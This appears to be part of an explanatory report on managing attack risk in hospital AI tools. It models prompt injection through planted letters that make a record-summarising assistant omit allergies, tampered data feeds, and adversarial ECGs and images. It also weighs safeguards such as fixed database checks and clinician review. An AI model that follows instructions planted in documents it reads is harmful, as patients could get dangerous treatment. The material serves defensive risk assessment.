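Withholding a tool until it passes an attack test can lower the share of attacks that succeed. Limiting what the tool can access mostly lowers the harm from each successful attack. Accepting residual risk means comparing the total expected harm from attacks with the tool's benefit. These approaches can be combined, and under ISO 14971, manufacturers are expected to reduce a risk as far as is practical before they argue that benefits outweigh it.

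The main disagreement is about what to do when nobody can estimate the number of attempted attacks. Some people would withhold the tool because they think the uncertainty is a reason to wait, while others accept the residual risk because they think a tool with a well-measured benefit shouldn't be held back for an estimate that may never be available. Limiting access to the tool avoids this disagreement, but only for the kinds of harm that the limits prevent.

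It seems best to start by limiting what the AI system can do, since this helps however many attacks occur. The hospital can then weigh the system's benefits against the remaining risk. Withholding AI makes most sense for individual functions, such as placing drug orders, where one successful attack could do serious harm and no separate check would catch it.

### A break-even calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the record assistant writes 10,000 summaries a week. Compared with ordinary care, it prevents 8 serious harms and causes 2 through ordinary mistakes. It prevents harm mostly by mentioning drug interactions and old test results that doctors would have missed. The net benefit, B, is 6 serious harms prevented per 10,000 uses.

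Now suppose an attacker gets a recorded allergy removed from a summary. Most such patients won't need the drug in question, and some doctors will notice, so the chance of serious harm, h, is 5%. The benefit and the harm are equal when the number of altered summaries is

B / h = 6 / 0.05 = 120 per 10,000 uses, or 1.2%.

If 30% of planted letters work, attackers would have to send one hospital 400 letters a week to reach the break-even number of 120. That would be an extraordinary campaign, so the calculation favours keeping the assistant. Good safeguards strengthen the case. If doctors catch half of the dangerous omissions that now get past them, h falls to 2.5% and the break-even number doubles to 240.

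The result depends heavily on the kind of attack:

| Invented situation | Altered summaries per 10,000 | Chance of serious harm from each | Serious harms caused | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planted letter | 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 5.95 |
| Many planted letters | 120 | 5% | 6 | 0 |
| Letters timed to arrive just before surgery | 12 | 50% | 6 | 0 |
| Tampering with the allergy feed | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | −44 |

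In the last row, the attacker tampers with the software that sends allergy data to the assistant instead of using letters, so every summary for the 1,000 patients with an allergy leaves it out. One successful attack then does more than eight times the harm that the assistant's benefit can offset that week.

Over a year, the assistant would still do more good than harm if attacks of this kind were active for less than 12% of the time, or about six weeks. An attack that the hospital detects within a day causes about 7 serious harms, while one that takes six months to detect causes about 1,300. Most of Abtahi and colleagues' estimates of the time needed to detect a poisoned model were six months or more.

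Somebody who knows that a patient is about to have an operation can also send the letter the week of the operation, when the patient is likely to get antibiotics. In the example, this raises h from 5% to 50% and cuts the break-even number from 120 to 12.

The actual frequency of attacks is the hardest number to find. Jung and Son point out that databases of device problems use broad codes such as "computer software problem", so even a reported incident may not be recognisable as an attack. Freyer and colleagues found that regulators accept qualitative judgements for this reason. A hospital can still use the break-even number by asking whether it would notice 120 altered summaries in a week. If it doesn't keep logs, it probably wouldn't, so it can't tell whether it is above or below break-even.

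An average also hides which patients benefit and which are harmed. Better summaries may help patients across the whole hospital, while the victims could be a few patients with an abusive partner or a public enemy. Exposing those patients may be unfair even if the total benefit outweighs the harm, especially if a simple restriction would protect them.

### Separate checks of risky actions

*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes building clinical AI around a core of fixed rules and using language models to add context. Checking would focus on the findings that could do the most damage. Cheap models would sort the cases, better models would examine the doubtful ones, and people would see only those that remain unresolved or carry high stakes. Without this filtering, reviewers could get so many false alarms that they stop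 paying attention.

For allergies, the fixed rule is that ordinary software compares each drug order with the allergy list in the database before the order reaches the pharmacy, and blocks any conflict. A planted letter can't influence this software because it doesn't read letters.

Adding a second language model is a weaker protection if both models read the same text. Suppose each one misses 10% of planted instructions. If their failures are independent, both will miss only 1%, but if they miss the same instructions, the figure will still be 10%. Sakib and colleagues' experiments with teams of AI agents suggest that shared failures are common, so a supplier that multiplies the two rates is probably overstating the protection.

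The check against the database has a different gap. It can't help a patient whose allergy is recorded only in a scanned letter.

### Can clinicians catch wrong or manipulated outputs?

Many suppliers rely on a clinician to review the AI's output, and this works in some trials. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial of the medical model AMIE, general cardiologists reported clinically significant made-up content in 6.5% of its responses. They usually identified it, and assessments made with the model's help had fewer errors overall. But the cardiologists often described the errors as mild, and none came from an attacker trying to evade their review.

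Experiments with deliberate errors are less encouraging. Sánchez describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Reader's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
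|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The error rate was far higher than in real products, and no patient's care depended on the answers, so the size of the drop may be different in a clinic. But the order of events is realistic for an attack, because an attacker can wait until staff trust a tool before tampering with it.

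Omissions by the AI also seem to be a problem. In an eye-tracking study, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The absence of a mark may have reassured them, much as a summary that omits an allergy might reassure a doctor.

Training doesn't reliably prevent doctors from being misled by an AI system's errors. In one trial, 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult a language model while they worked through six cases. Half of the doctors got suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the cases, and this group reasoned less accurately than the other. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the training helped a little or not at all.

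*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education and AI, describes a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were unaided. It also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, and that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the gain. A hospital that gives such a tool mainly to junior staff at night could therefore get most of the tool's benefit but also most of its risk.

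Advice from people can have these effects too. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. A colleague's careless summary could mislead a doctor in the same way, but an AI system could mislead far more doctors in the same time.

Tampering with medical signals and images can also be hard to see. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019), specialists shown pairs of heart traces, one original and one smoothly altered, picked out the altered trace 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The model misdiagnosed 98.6% of the altered traces used in a related test. A doctor on a ward would have no original for comparison, so spotting the alteration would be harder. Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists* reports a more recent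 study, published in *Radiology*, which found that radiologists couldn't easily distinguish AI-generated X-rays from real ones.

A specialist may notice a crude attack. *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021) describes a hardware attack that adds obvious noise to the ECG trace, and states that a specialist who looked at it would become suspicious.

An alteration too small for a person to see will often leave a trace looking like the same diagnosis, so a cardiologist who reads it before seeing the model's answer can still be right without noticing the tampering. The danger comes when the model's answer appears first, or when nobody reads the trace because the model called it normal. Review also protects an image reader better than it protects the record assistant, because a radiologist has the whole image on the screen, while a doctor with a summary has to look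 for whatever is missing.

The American Medical Association argues that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from clinical AI when much of its development and installation is outside their control, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). The association has an interest in limiting its members' liability, but the experiments support its argument. A hospital should count clinician review as protection only to the extent that its own staff catch planted errors in a test.

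### What happens when systems go down

An attack can also make a tool unavailable, and the hospital then depends on its fallback procedures. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) collected 316 reported harms, 132 from 59 published studies and 184 from Reddit posts. One of those studies, by Neprash and colleagues, found that deaths in hospital rose by 34% to 38% while systems were down because of ransomware. It estimated that attacks on US hospitals killed 69 to 76 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people, between 2016 and 2021.

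Patients at other hospitals suffered too. Among patients who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% at hospitals near one under attack. The second figure may rest on very few people, since one such survivor among 22 patients would produce it. But other studies found longer waits and more ambulances at neighbouring emergency departments. A hospital that considers only its own patients will underestimate the harm from an outage.

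Many of the failures involved information that staff normally look up. Clinicians had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory, and radiographers couldn't check whether patients were allergic to the dye used in scans. One study reported that if staff missed an allergy at admission, they were unlikely to pick it up later on the ward.

These attacks disabled whole hospital networks, so their effects were much worse than if only the record assistant had failed. The Reddit posts are also a self-selected sample, and most of the 59 studies were qualitative. But the finding that one attack can disable both a tool and its fallback still applies. If the whole network is down, nurses can't use the electronic record in place of the assistant, so the ward needs recent allergy and medication lists on paper or on a separate computer.

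Staff also have to remember how to work without the tool. In colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared only the three months before with the three months after and had no control group, so different patients or seasonal changes could explain the drop. If the doctors did lose skill, a fallback procedure that works in the first year of using a tool may work less well in the third.

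### An assurance case for the record assistant

An assurance case is a written argument that connects a claim to evidence and states the remaining doubts. It is useful here because the hospital must state what it is relying on. For example, a hospital might claim that, for the next six months, a planted letter can't by itself cause a patient to receive penicillin despite an allergy on the hospital's list. The test results in this example are invented.

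| Argument | Evidence | Open doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can't edit the allergy list | All 50 attempts to make it do so failed | An update could widen its permissions |
| Ordinary software blocks any order that conflicts with the list | It blocked all 300 test orders, including 12 for which a planted letter had removed the allergy from the summary | Staff can override a block in an emergency and may start doing so from habit |
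| The list is reasonably complete | Pharmacists asked 200 patients about their allergies and found 6 missing from the list | Patients may forget an allergy too |
| Staff can check allergies during an outage | A ward used printed lists in a two-hour drill | The lists would be out of date after a few days |

If each of the 300 summaries had a planted letter behind it, the attack succeeded 4% of the time. That rate would be far above the earlier goal of at most 1 success in 1,000, but the claim still holds because it doesn't depend on the model resisting attack. The 300 blocked orders give 95% confidence that the software misses fewer than about 1% of similar orders.

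The claim also doesn't cover the 3% of patients in the pharmacists' sample whose allergies were missing from the list, who may be in more danger than anyone an attacker is likely to target. It doesn't cover a letter that makes the assistant leave out kidney disease either, because this hospital has no automatic check for that. Until it has one, doctors should look up kidney function themselves before prescribing a drug whose safe use depends on it.

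Several of the guidance documents that Freyer and colleagues reviewed say that benefit-risk analysis should continue after a product goes on sale. The hospital should reopen its case when six months have passed, or earlier if any of these things happens:

- The supplier changes the model, or the hospital gives the assistant a new tool, permission or source of documents.
- Somebody publishes an attack that works on a similar system.
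- A summary leaves out something important and the logs don't explain why.
- Staff start overriding the block more often.
- The supplier announces that it will stop supporting the product.

### Three tools compared

The same level of security can be good enough for one tool and far too low for another.

| | Note-writer | Image reader | Agent that can place orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely route for an attacker | Speech during the visit | An altered or replaced scan | Letters, messages and replies from other software |
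| What the clinician can check against | Memory of the visit | The image | The record, if anyone looks before the order goes through |
| Damage before review | Little, if the clinician signs each note promptly | Little, if someone reads every scan | Possibly a wrong drug or a cancelled test |
| Most useful safeguard | Prompt review | A reading made before seeing the AI's answer | Fixed rules that block dangerous orders |

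A doctor who signs a note ten minutes after the visit can probably spot an invented symptom, but one who signs thirty notes at the end of the day has to check them against a much weaker memory of each visit. Once an error is in the record, other clinicians and AI tools will treat it as fact.

In breast screening, the measured benefit of AI image readers is large enough to justify accepting some residual risk. AI support reduced the screen-reading workload by 44% in the MASAI trial, but hospitals should be careful about how they use the time saved. A hospital that saves time by having fewer people look at each scan also has fewer people who could notice that the AI is wrong.

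Relying on an agent that places orders requires much stronger evidence, because its mistakes can take effect before anyone reviews them. The agent can do most of the same work by drafting orders for a doctor to sign. The over-reliance experiments show that the doctor's signature is weak protection by itself, but requiring it leaves time for the allergy check and the pharmacist's review.

### Granting autonomy in stages

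Zabolotnii and colleagues propose that clinical AI should earn autonomy in three stages. In the first, it only watches for problems and alerts people. In the second, it makes recommendations, and people review all of them. In the third, it can act directly in a few clearly defined situations under continued supervision. Some tools already perform a narrow task with considerable independence. For example, Sánchez describes a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking each result. In a trial of 900 people, it detected 87.2% of cases.

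The record assistant could start by flagging possible drug interactions, then draft prescriptions, and later book routine follow-up appointments without approval. An unwanted appointment is easy to cancel if somebody notices it in time. Cancelling an existing appointment is riskier, because the patient may not find out until treatment is late. The hospital could leave cancellations to staff for that reason.

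Zabolotnii and colleagues' plan would expand the AI's autonomy as evidence of stable, reliable behaviour builds up. But such evidence is little help in judging security, and each stage gives attackers more reason to attack. Planted text that could earlier cause only a spurious alert can change a patient's care at the third stage.

Before giving the assistant new permissions, the hospital should attack a test copy that already has them, having decided in advance what result would stop the change. It should also be able to restore the previous permissions within minutes, and should practise doing so while staff still remember how to book appointments themselves.
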